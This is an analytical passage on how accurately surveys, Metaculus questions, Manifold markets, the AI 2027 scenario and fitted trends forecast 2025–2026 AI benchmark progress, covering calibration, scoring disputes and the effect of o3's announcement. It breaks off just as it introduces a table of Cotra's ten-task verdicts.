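On OSWorld, respondents instead forecast too little progress. They expected AI to close about three-quarters of the gap between the best score at the time, 24.5%, and the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved, but AI closed all of it. Those who gave low forecasts tended to think that the tasks depended on interpreting images of the screen, which language models did poorly, while those who gave high forecasts saw mainly engineering obstacles that more work would remove. Epoch AI thinks the worry about images was overdone, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though few people knew this when the survey was open.

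A trader commenting on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* pointed to CoAct-1, a system whose developers claimed a score of 60.76% in early August 2025. The survey's rules limited cost, and the developers did not report what CoAct-1 cost to run. If the score counts, AI reached the forecast level nearly five months early. However, scores from different parts of the year are not strictly comparable, because XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark.

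The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was good, but its closeness to the outcome of 1.13 is partly luck, because that outcome is less certain than the other three. Respondents forecast the average score over seven problems, and METR tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the source of the 1.13, on only five. If Gemini had scored 0.6 on each of the other two, its average would have been 0.98. If it had scored 1.5 on each, the average would have been 1.24. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which no one had tested on RE-Bench, might have done better than Gemini.

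The rules for RE-Bench also differed from those for SWE-bench Verified. According to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, a market that copied the survey question, an AI system could make many attempts at a problem and keep the best, as long as the computing cost no more than paying a person to do equally good work. The organisers allowed repeated attempts because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. At the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with a score of 0.61, after 128 half-hour attempts at each problem that cost about $1,300 in total. The median expert reached 0.66 in eight hours, and an expert at the 90th percentile reached 1.22. Respondents were therefore forecasting that AI would go from roughly average to near the top of a group of skilled engineers in a year.

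### Were the ranges wide enough?

Between 36% and 39% of those who answered a benchmark question also gave a valid 80% range. Epoch AI reports how many of these ranges contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
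| All five | 684 | 81.4% |

The total is very close to the 80% that good calibration requires, but it comes from only five outcomes. One more surprise as large as Cybench would have put it below 80%. People who gave a range may also have thought harder about the question than those who did not.

The 85.8% figure for OSWorld may be out of date. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6% in its main table. The appendix with the figures for the ranges still has 66.3%, so the 85.8% was probably calculated from the old outcome. The median forecast was 60%, so more ranges probably ended between 66.3% and 72.6% than started there, and the true share is therefore probably lower. This makes little difference to the total, which is 80.4% without OSWorld.

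### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project counts 138 people on the final leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Binksmith and colleagues found that the later forecasts were generally higher.

FrontierMath shows the effect most clearly, because OpenAI's o3 announcement raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The combined median was almost exactly right because the early forecasts, which were far too low, were offset by a larger group of later ones that were somewhat too high. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, the survey's median for this benchmark would have been far too low.

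Respondents' different starting points also complicate the SWE-bench result. The pace ratio is 0.78 for respondents who started from 55%, but 0.56 for those who started from o3's 71.7%, as some plainly did. Others seem to have started from 55% because the survey form showed that figure until the organisers updated it several weeks in.

Higher forecasts after o3 would have reduced the errors on Cybench and OSWorld and increased the error on SWE-bench Verified. Overall, the extra information seems to have helped the late respondents. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st on the leaderboard and 8th among those who answered before o3, so the top 41 places went to 8 early respondents and 33 late ones. If places had been proportional to the size of each group, early respondents would have taken about 14.

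Response dates matter when comparing the survey with other forecasters. People who answered the same question on 1 December and 15 January had very different evidence, so the combined median doesn't represent a forecast made on either date.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Epoch AI reports that the first group scored an average of −0.014 on the five benchmark questions and the second group +0.059, where higher is better. The p-value is 0.39, so two equally skilled groups would differ by at least this much 39% of the time.

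The difference between the groups was not significant, and the sample was large enough to exclude a big one. The p-value implies that the advantage of the group with longer timelines was probably between −0.09 and 0.24, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. That range accounts only for chance in who answered, not in how the benchmarks moved. If every benchmark had moved like Cybench, the people with short timelines would probably have scored higher.

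AI Futures Project notes that the group's median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that its benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as everyone else, so the same reasoning would also put AI on course for their later dates.

Epoch AI explains why benchmarks cannot settle the debate over AI timelines. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect rapid progress but consider it weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who argues that human-level AI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, who expected it around 2031. They disagree largely over what a high benchmark score means. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick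 feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

### The leaderboard

Three members of the AI Futures Project who agreed to be named did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most on Cybench, where AI progressed faster than respondents as a whole expected, and on public concern about technology, which grew more slowly than expected. Their worst results relative to other respondents came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. Two of their colleagues helped run the survey, so the three may have known the benchmarks better than most respondents.

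Cotra came third, even though she answered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. She writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. A forecaster can rank high and still make sizeable errors, because the ranking only compares respondents with each other.

Neither AI Futures Project nor Epoch AI gives the scoring formula in its account of the results, so it is hard to say more about what the ranks measure. Average scores near zero suggest that the method compares each respondent with the rest of the group, since zero would be a perfect result under a Brier score or an absolute error. The range from −6 to 2 suggests that the worst respondents were much further from the average than the best. Without the formula, an outsider cannot check whether the scoring rule is proper or whether it adjusts for answers given before o3.

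Another limitation is the small number of questions. Only ten produced an outcome, and several of those outcomes were correlated. With 413 people competing on so few questions, some would finish near the top by luck, and telling them apart from skilled forecasters would require a second year of results.

### Risk ratings and revenue

Four yes/no questions concerned OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a model would reach "Medium" for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI reported both ratings within months. The median was 30% for a "High" rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that question also resolved as yes. The organisers annulled the question on persuasion after OpenAI dropped the category.

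The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the weapons question, the average would be 0.14. Respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 can. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul this question as well, but they did not.

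The survey's largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and whose questions resolve on 31 December 2026. One question is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces it. The organisers will fit a trend to METR's results for the leading models. A shorter doubling time means faster progress, so a forecast that is too high underestimates the speed of progress. If METR releases a clear successor to its current test, of comparable difficulty, the organisers will use that instead.

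Another question, Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, concerns a test of AI research whose tasks OpenAI controls. The organisers will annul the question if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026. This rule is reasonable, but it could bias the record. If OpenAI were more likely to publish a high score than a low one, the question would tend to count only when forecasters had predicted too low a score.

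Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, shortly before the survey closed. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. If other respondents made the same mistake, they will have underestimated progress on software in 2026 after overestimating it on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

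## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

AI Digest's survey closed in January 2025, so respondents could not revise their forecasts later in the year. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people can change their answers until a question closes, and the site keeps a running group forecast. On a prediction market, traders move the forecast by buying and selling. Metaculus has the longer record on AI, and analysts disagree about which way its forecasters have erred.

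### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, research paper counts and economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto used the "Metaculus prediction" at the time each question closed. Metaculus calculates this group forecast by giving more weight to people with good records, then moving the result towards the extremes to correct for common human biases.

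Prieto's test for bias uses each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, as with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He reversed the percentiles on those questions so that a high percentile always meant the forecast was too slow. He then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the largest gap, at any point from 0 to 100, between the share of percentiles below that point and the share expected from an even spread. With 69 questions, the gap must reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level.

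Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias, but only because errors in different groups cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers. They slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that. The difference in bias between the benchmark questions and the computing and paper questions was statistically significant.

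The benchmark result matters most for coding and agents. In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. That seems reasonable. His significance tests overstate the evidence by treating the questions as independent, but other forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress at about the same time. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters he commissioned to predict four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, did poorly in the first year, with results at the far upper end of their predicted ranges.

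The overestimates on the other questions are less informative about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. The largest errors on the computing questions came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics processors, which Prieto attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference dates.

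Forecasters who overestimated an outcome tended to miss by a lot. Outcomes below the median forecast were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile.

### The dispute over accuracy

The tournament's average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus (those that ask for a number or a date). A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range scores 0. In base 2, a score of 0.70 means that forecasters typically gave the outcome 1.6 times as much probability as the even spread did, and 2.17 means 4.5 times as much. Prieto concluded that the tournament's forecasters had only narrowly beaten chance.

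Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected that scoring forecasts at the close was unfair to the tournament. Many of its questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. When a question closes shortly before it resolves, forecasters may already know most of the answer, and such questions raise the site-wide average. He preferred a score averaged over the time a question is open, so that a forecast that stands for two days counts twice as much as one that stands for a day. He expected this to change the numbers but not the general picture, and Prieto accepted the point as an important caveat.

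Mühlbacher's objection stands despite Prieto's finding that scores in the tournament were no worse on questions with a longer gap between close and resolution. Prieto compared gaps of under a year with gaps of about two years, which reveals little about questions that close just before the outcome.

Mühlbacher also questioned using an even spread as the standard for chance. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat it, but a forecaster who knows the exact odds may do no better. For the sum of two dice, such a forecaster would beat an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because the even spread scores better whenever a rare total comes up.

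Neither objection affects the finding on bias, because it depends on where outcomes fell within the forecasts, not on how the tournament compares with the rest of the site.

### Why an earlier analysis found the opposite

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Dillon, a volunteer at Rethink Priorities, used the community prediction, which is roughly the median forecast, from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 41 yes/no questions about AI developments, 11 resolved as yes, while the forecasts implied about 17.5. If the questions were independent, 11 or fewer would resolve as yes by chance only 2.5% of the time. Dillon warned that they probably were not independent. A correlation of 0.05 between each pair of outcomes would raise the probability to about 10%.

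The site's date questions are no evidence that its forecasts were too slow, even though six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than the median forecast. Looking only at resolved questions favours early arrivals, so Dillon also checked the ones still open, for a total of 41. Forecasters had given 11 of these at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Their probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of the 11 would resolve on average, but only four had.

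Progress was faster than forecast on eight of 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight. That agrees with Prieto's result across all his questions. Dillon did not separate benchmarks from paper counts and hardware, so a bias on benchmarks could have gone unnoticed. Overconfidence was a clearer problem. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been.

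The two analyses disagree mostly because they rely on different kinds of question. Dillon's evidence of excessive optimism comes from yes/no questions that were open for a median of 77 days. A yes resolution required somebody to attempt the task, succeed, and report it in the form the rules required. Dillon noted cases where nobody seemed to have tried, and one where a system met the technical requirements but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal. A benchmark question needs only one good score from any of many developers. The same forecasters could easily expect too many specific events within a few months and too little progress on benchmarks over a year or more.

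The sample dates also matter, because Dillon's sample ended in July 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, while Prieto's ran until June 2023. Reading the forecasts early probably also made the excess on yes/no questions look larger. Forecasters lower their probabilities as a deadline approaches without the event happening, so a reading at the close would have shown a smaller excess.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, March 2023) is sometimes cited alongside these analyses, but it measures the accuracy of forecasts, not the direction of their errors. It reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community's yes/no forecasts on AI, compared with 0.126 for the whole site. Grilo called the AI score close to random. Metaculus staff replied in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (May 2023) that this score covered only some of the relevant questions. Using a wider set of categories,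 they counted 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI and got a score of 0.207. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, because many of the questions had very uncertain outcomes.

This is a fair defence of the community's calibration, but the forecasters did little to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In Grilo's data, 36.5% of the AI events happened, and a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. On Dillon's 41 questions, a constant 27% would also have done better, scoring 0.196 against the community's 0.203. Nobody knew those percentages in advance, but a crowd with good insight into individual questions should beat them.

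The Metaculus community did better on the 88 continuous AI questions. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over each question's range. The scores have no unit because Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1.

### Coding and computer-use questions on Metaculus

Metaculus also hosted the questions from AI Digest's 2025 survey, and a few people answered them there. The earliest forecasts in the table below are probably from December 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, because the FrontierMath forecast was still 14% and o3 scored about 25%. The later forecasts come from the Metaculus questions *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* and *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), both from December 2024, and from its question on OSWorld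 in February 2025. The number of forecasters is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Earliest forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% (4) | 79.8% (5) | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 52.3% (3) | 70.8% (10) | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62.3% (3) | 70.3% (8) | 82% |

All six forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. The earliest ones missed by an average of 14.5 points, about the same as the median forecasts in AI Digest's much larger survey. The later ones missed by an average of 4.9 points.

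These results can't show that the Metaculus crowd has any particular skill or bias. When only three people have answered, the median is the middle person's answer. The SWE-bench and OSWorld forecasts had each moved by 12 or 13 points in the previous week. An average error based on three benchmarks and a few people could easily have been much larger or smaller.

The best forecast in this group came later. By 18 June 2025, the median forecast for OSWorld from 11 people on Metaculus was 72.3%, 0.3 points below the outcome. This was six months before the outcome and nearly two months before CoAct-1's claimed score of 60.76%. The last forecasts before the questions closed were close to the outcomes for all three benchmarks, but they may reflect scores from the final weeks, so they don't test foresight.

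Metaculus users also forecast when models would reach fixed scores on SWE-bench Verified. The question about a 75% score opened in August 2024, and Metaculus resolved it as 12 June 2025. In early 2025, the median of nine forecasters was 29 July, about seven weeks too late. At resolution, the median of 11 forecasters was 2 August.

That small error makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because some forecasters had not updated their answers. The final distribution still gave a 25% chance to dates before 19 March 2025, although no system had reached 75% by then. That included a 5% chance for dates before the question opened. If we exclude the dates before 19 March and interpolate the remaining probability linearly, the median moves to around the end of December 2025, which is about six months too late.

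Early forecasters expected models to reach 75% later than they did, but their forecasts for 90% were too early. An early median for the 90% question, from 13 people on Metaculus, was 21 September 2025, but the best score was still 80.9% in February 2026. The early medians for the two questions imply that models would need about eight weeks to get from 75% to 90%, but they needed more than eight months.

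An older question on Metaculus, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), attracted more people, with 25 forecasters. It opened in March 2024 and asked for the best score before 2025 on the original benchmark, from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn. The final median was 30.9%, and the outcome was 29.4%. Without an earlier forecast, the result shows only that the crowd's forecast was slightly too high when the answer was almost known.

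### Manifold's prices in February 2025

Manifold ran play-money and cash-prize markets on the same survey questions, divided into score ranges. It closed the prize markets early and paid traders at the prices on 12 or 13 February 2025. This provides a record of prices more than ten months before the deadline.

The table shows those prices for five Manifold markets: *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, the matching market on OSWorld, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (on RE-Bench) and *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

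| Benchmark | Traders | Band with the outcome | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 15 | 75–85% | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| OSWorld | 9 | 70–80% | 43% | 21% | 37% |
| Cybench | 7 | 75–85% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| RE-Bench | 6 | 1.0–1.2 | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| FrontierMath | 14 | 40–45% | 15% | 12% | 74% |

On OSWorld and Cybench, the median of the prices was in the correct band. On the other three benchmarks it was above the correct band, so these forecasts overestimated progress. The early Metaculus forecasts underestimated progress, but probably more because of their timing than any difference between platforms. OpenAI announced o3 between the two sets of forecasts, and the announcement also raised the forecasts in AI Digest's survey.

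The prices were not very informative. Dividing the probability equally among the bands would have given each 14% to 17%, and traders gave the correct band 12% to 24%.

Adding up the prices of all bands at or above a threshold gives a yes/no forecast. Traders gave SWE-bench Verified an 81% chance of reaching at least 75%, which happened, for a Brier score of 0.04. They gave it a 57% chance of reaching at least 85%, which did not happen, for a Brier score of 0.33. They gave OSWorld a 57% chance of reaching at least 70%, which happened, for a Brier score of 0.18.

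The play-money market on SWE-bench drew more people. In or before October 2025, 51 traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* gave the correct band a 59% probability and put most of the remaining probability on the 85% to 90% band. That forecast was better than the one in February, but the traders had up to eight more months of results to use.

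### How few markets can be scored

Very few markets on coding and agents have clear wording, a dated price from well before the deadline and a known outcome. Apart from those above, the clearest case is the Manifold market on METR's 80% time horizon, where traders gave an 86% chance to a result that METR published less than three weeks later. The cases scored here include no markets on gold-level results in programming contests, or on agents that book travel, buy goods or file forms unaided, though platforms may have listed some.

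The larger markets tend to be about which company is ahead. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on which company has the best model on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model at the end of December* tracks a similar group of markets for December 2025 with $2.4 million in trading, while trading in Manifold's prize markets on the survey benchmarks was at most a few hundred units of its prize currency. Markets on which company leads can't show whether people underestimated or overestimated the pace of AI progress, because one company will lead however quickly they all advance. The same applies to Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, which resolved to Anthropic.

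### What a market price measures

If a share pays 100 when an event happens and trades at 60, people usually read the price as a 60% chance of the event. That reading assumes someone would have corrected the price if it were wrong, but in a thin market there may be nobody to do so. When only two people had traded in the prize market on RE-Bench, Manifold showed a 40% chance of a score below 1.0, and each band had close to an equal share of the probability. By the time six people had traded, the chance of a score below 1.0 had fallen to 21%. A trader in the SWE-bench prize market complained that traders could bet only pennies.

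Manifold leaves markets with fewer than 15 traders out of its own calibration figures, as Prieto mentions. Of the markets in the table above, only the SWE-bench market has at least 15. A scorer can still record the other markets' prices, but should treat them as the views of a few people.

The cost of tying up money also distorts prices, especially near 0 and 100. In Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, shares in "Below 70%" still cost 6 after a system had scored 73.2% on 22 May 2025. A trader pointed out that betting against that outcome was very safe "if you have capital". The bet would cost 94 and return 100 at the end of the year, a gain of 6.4%. Traders with a better use for the money would not make it, so the price does not necessarily mean that traders believed "Below 70%" had a 6% chance. The log score is very sensitive to such errors, so the Brier score is safer for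 prices near the extremes.

A market price also reflects the chance that the platform will rule in an unexpected way. The play-money market on OSWorld resolved to the 70–80% band on 17 January 2026, more than two weeks after the deadline, when that band was last priced at only 83%. Traders on Manifold had argued about whether to count results from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark. Eli Lifland had told one of them that he might estimate a score for the original version or annul the question. The doubt was reasonable, since Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3%, in the band below. Much of the remaining 17% probably reflected uncertainty about the ruling rather than about what AI could do.

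In an extreme case, a price can be mostly a forecast of the judge's opinion. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 51% with 50 traders. If no AI system out-forecast the community and no late negative result appeared, the market's creator would pay out according to their own probability that an existing system could have done so. If traders saw a 30% chance that a system would succeed, and otherwise expected the creator to settle on 30%, the fair price would be 30% + 70% × 30% = 51%. Scoring that price as a probability of the event would make the traders look far more optimistic than they were.

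A price can therefore be scored against the platform's payout or against an independent judgement of what AI systems achieved. The first score measures how well traders predicted the payout, including any quirks of the ruling. The second measures how well they predicted AI progress, but only if the rules were clear enough that traders weren't also betting on how the judge would rule. In both cases, the scorer should choose the date of the price in advance. The last price before resolution is usually the most accurate, but it is the least useful for judging whether anyone anticipated the milestone.

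## Scenarios, fitted trends and individual forecasters

Some forecasters predicted similar milestones to the surveys and markets, but without combining many people's forecasts. One group wrote a detailed scenario, another fitted curves to past benchmark scores, and several people published their own probabilities. Many of these forecasts concern SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, RE-Bench or METR's time horizon, so their errors can be compared with those of the surveys and markets.

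### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate all coding early in 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. The group graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on them ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The group gives each prediction a multiplier which, like the pace ratio, is below 1 when progress is slower than forecast. Dividing the time from the scenario's start to a predicted date by the multiplier gives the time needed at the slower pace. January 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's start in April 2025, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, so at 65% of the pace the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029.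 The group reports these dates before allowing for an expected slowdown in computing power and hiring.

The largest miss on coding was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the group puts the actual best at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The pace ratio is 2.5/13, or 0.19. Metaculus accepted a score of 75% on 12 June 2025, but using that figure only raises the ratio to 0.23. AI systems passed 85% at some point between February and September 2026, at least seven months late. The scenario was therefore further off than AI Digest's survey, whose respondents expected 88% half a year later. (The scenario's forecast for OSWorld depends on which edition of the benchmark it meant, which the next section covers.)

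The result for the 80% time horizon depends on which of two curves counts as the forecast. METR's measurements moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same forecasting model. A track record should use 0.66, because the original curve is the forecast people saw. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging whether the underlying model deserves any trust.

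### Does the average hold up?

The grading covers 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The group instead averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, so that computing power would not dominate the result. This gives 58% to 66%.

A rough calculation from the published figures supports the group's choice not to use the plain average, at least for readers interested in capabilities. The group judged growth in computing power to be mostly on pace. If its seven predictions about computing power averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. If the seven averaged 90%, the other eight averaged 62%. The higher totals therefore depend heavily on computing power, which is an input to AI progress and a poor measure of what the systems can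 do.

But averaging by category gives more weight to the least reliable number in the set, "uplift", which is the factor by which AI tools speed up software research at AI companies. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and it scored only 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that the score is so low because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. They did so after a METR trial found that early-2025 coding tools slowed developers down.

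The choice of starting value can change a scenario's score a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scenario had uplift growing from 1.2 to 1.5, and the forecasters later decide that it really grew from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the old starting value, the gain is 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, or 17%. Measured from the revised one, it is 0.25 out of 0.3, or 83%. The first figure is a fair score for the predicted level of uplift but a poor measure of how fast uplift grew. AI Futures Project has said that the grading is arguably too harsh on the scenario for this reason.

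The grading appears to include two predictions about uplift. Without those and the seven on computing power, the remaining six averaged between 65% and 77% of the forecast pace. The scenario was too fast under all of these averages, though estimates of the actual pace range from 53% to 84% of the forecast. A single average is not very useful for coding alone, because SWE-bench moved at about a fifth of the expected pace while the time horizon moved at either two-thirds of that pace or slightly above it.

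In July 2026 AI Futures Project revised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Some of the increase reflects real events. Lifland noted on Second Thoughts that company valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario after moving at 44% of its pace, and that revenue was further ahead than before.

But the group had also changed the list, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing a score of about 20% raises an average in the sixties even if nothing else changes, so the move from 65% to 75% does not show that AI sped up by that much. Dropping old items makes sense when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a record of accuracy has to include missed forecasts.

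### Curves fitted to past scores

Two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast three benchmarks from past data alone. Their method has two steps. They took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

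rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is the inverse of log-odds, so the two steps together give a straight line in log-odds against time. An earlier section drew the same kind of trend baseline from a single month of SWE-bench scores, but this one uses far more data. It was also public before the outcomes were known, so no scorer could have chosen it to make the survey look good or bad.

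Pimpale and colleagues first tried the method on 38 existing models and six older benchmarks, using earlier models to predict later ones. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Replacing the ratings with a summary of each model's other benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but those scores were not always available for the leading models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the trial was weak evidence of how well the method would work over a year.

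They made a low and a high forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to get the best from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. The low forecast assumes the simple set-up, and the high forecast also draws on public leaderboards. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the survey medians and the outcomes Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025.

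| Benchmark | Fitted trend, low | Fitted trend, high | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best scores anyone reported, so they should be compared with the high forecasts. The trend was 6 points too high on SWE-bench (4 using the 85% given elsewhere in the same paper) and 16 points too low on Cybench. Scoring the low forecasts properly would require running the newer models in the original simple set-up.

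With the fitted trend as the baseline, the survey's skill score is −0.16 on SWE-bench and −0.25 on Cybench. These negative scores mean that the several hundred respondents, many of them with experience in AI, did slightly worse than the fitted trends. The survey and the trends erred in the same directions, which suggests that many respondents were extrapolating in much the same way.

On RE-Bench, by contrast, the survey was closer than the trend, missing by 0.03 rather than 0.40. Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, which METR had tested without much effort at elicitation. They therefore gave no high forecast and warned that the forecast they did give might be too low. The survey's rules allowed repeated attempts, so its respondents forecast a more generous measure. The outcome also covers only five of the seven problems, but no plausible result on the other two would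 bring it down to 0.73.

The Cybench forecast may have had a milder form of the same problem. The high and low forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-bench, and Pimpale and colleagues thought this was because few people had yet tried hard to get good scores on Cybench. A curve fitted to those early scores will be too low once developers try harder. Pimpale and colleagues also fitted the curve mostly to models from before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and cautioned that reasoning models might speed up progress.

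The paper's high forecast had SWE-bench Verified reaching 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026 and had reached 97.0% by 1 September, so the central date was at most about a month too late or six months too early. For an RE-Bench score of 1, the central date was December 2026, roughly a year too late if the 1.13 score is right. The interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the outcome, but it was so wide that this is only weak evidence of accuracy.

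### An 85% forecast for SWE-bench

At the end of 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave an 85% chance that a leading AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Vals AI's 97.0% score for Claude Opus 5 is dated 1 September, a day after the deadline, but AI Futures Project discussed the model's results in its July update, so the model existed well before the deadline. The forecast came true and has a Brier score of 0.02.

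The forecast was bolder than it may look in hindsight. The best accepted score had risen from 70% in early May 2025 to 80.9% at the end of December. Continuing that rise in log-odds for eight more months gives 88.6%, just short of the threshold. Ren and Khoja correctly expected AI to beat the recent trend on a benchmark where the survey had just been too optimistic.

They also gave a 90% chance that AI agents would, by the end of March 2027, succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 met that condition in February 2026, though the lower end of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours. Because of censoring, this prediction should not be tallied until its deadline, like most of their others, which run to 2027 or later.

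### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 include tasks that no benchmark covers. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, she named two tasks in each of five categories, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The table summarises her verdicts from Planned Obsolescence (2026).

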